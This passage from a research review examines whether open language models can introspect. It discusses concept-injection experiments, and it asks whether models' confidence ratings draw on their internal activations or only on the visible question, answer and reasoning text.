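In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters showed no ability to report internal changes. Ferrara altered the residual stream, an attention head or a feature (a direction in the activations identified using a separately trained network), then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports distinguished real changes from shams with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

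The test could detect the ability in a model that had it. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials. The ordinary models also contained the information. Linear probes detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, and made no errors at the last layer before the output.

Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but it was less confident in that answer after a real change than after a sham (AUROC 0.647). This doesn't establish that its confidence predicts whether the answer is right. If the model always answered "no change", it was more confident when it was right, but if it always answered "change", it was more confident when it was wrong.

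The disturbance could also have lowered confidence directly, for example by making the model's next-token probabilities more even. Ruling this out requires comparing the real changes with random ones that disrupt the output equally, and Ferrara achieved that match in only one of the eight models.

Ferrara's null result suggests that the ability is narrow in open models. It doesn't flatly contradict the mechanistic study, which tested each model with the layer, strength and concepts chosen to give it the best chance of success.

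*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026), the latest overall assessment, repeats concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and tests explanations that don't involve introspection. It also examines how models' accurate reports relate to their tendency to deny having mental states because they are AIs. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller thinks researchers with access to those models should have to show that they differ from the ones tested.

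The review covers concept injection, not ratings of confidence, effort or ability, so its conclusion doesn't directly apply to those ratings. Ordinary training does little to teach a model to detect injected vectors, but it may teach a model to evaluate answers, because doing so can help it predict the text that follows. A model could therefore fail every concept-injection test and still base its confidence ratings on an internal signal.

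### Confidence and the visible text

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a reader may be able to tell how sure it is. For example, the text might consider Sydney and Melbourne before settling on Canberra as the capital of Australia. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), Podolak and Verma found that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model gave much more useful confidence ratings when it reasoned at length before answering. A separate model that saw only the reasoning could reconstruct very similar ratings. The ratings may therefore just summarise the alternatives that the reasoning mentions.

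This shows that the text is enough to produce similar ratings, but not that the model relies only on the text. The original model's ratings probably contain information that the text lacks if they predict correctness better than the reader's in cases where the two differ.

Without written reasoning, the visible text is mostly the question and the answer. Several confidence experiments keep this text fixed while changing the activations. Kumaran and colleagues steered, ablated and swapped activations at the line break and blocked attention to it. Miao and Ungar's steering and Zhao and colleagues' ablations at the rating position also left the text unchanged. A reader who saw only this text would have had no reason to change the rating, so these interventions must have affected the ratings through the activations. Zhao and colleagues' search for the overconfidence circuit did change the text,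 because they replaced the model's answer with a different one.

However, an intervention on the activations doesn't show that the rating normally contains privileged information. Without the intervention, Gemma computes the line-break signal from the question and answer, and another model could compute a similar signal from the same text. Gemma also gave lower ratings to GPT-4o's wrong answers when they were less plausible, so it can evaluate answers it didn't produce.

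Researchers could test for privileged access by comparing a model's self-ratings with a second model's ratings of the same answers, as in the test proposed for effort. The comparison would be more informative if both models rated how consistently the first model gives the same answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. A second model that is better at geography will be better at spotting a wrong capital, even without any information about the first model. But that skill may not help it predict that the first model answers "Sydney" half the time when asked for the capital of Australia.

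Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked how consistently they chose the same option, so a model that always answered "Sydney" would tend to be confident even if that answer was wrong.

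Higher confidence on questions that a model answers consistently is a promising sign of privileged access, because consistency is a fact about the model itself. But most models are probably consistent on easy questions, so a model could produce this pattern just by judging how easy each question is. The evidence would be stronger if a model's confidence followed its own consistency more closely than it followed other models' consistency on the same questions.

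Even then, the model could begin working out the answer and base its confidence on how far one option is ahead, without needing a representation of its own processing. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. A model could do this by simulating its own response. This would give it information that a reader lacks, but would involve only the computation it would use to respond.

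Singh and colleagues also use "second-order" in a stricter sense than Fleming and Daw. A model might evaluate its answer "Canberra" separately from the process that produced it, but that evaluation could still be entirely about Canberra and not about the model.

Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that a signal represents the model's own processing. The signal should generalise to all the cases it supposedly covers. The model should use the signal as information about its own processing, for example to decide when to hedge. Researchers should also be able to separate what the signal represents from the cue that triggers it.

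The confidence signal has some support on the first two points. The probe for judging whether one sentence follows from another also predicted Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers, and steering Gemma 4 along a direction derived from its ratings changed how often it withheld answers. But a signal that represented only how plausible the answer is could also explain both findings.

Researchers could test whether the signal behind a model's ratings reflects more than an answer's plausibility. They could find answers that the model rates as equally plausible when the prompt attributes them to someone else, but that it originally chose by very different margins. If the model rates these answers differently when the prompt presents them as its own, even after researchers control for the general effect of ownership on ratings, the signal would seem to carry some information about how the model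 reached its answer. If the model rates them the same, the signal probably represents only plausibility.
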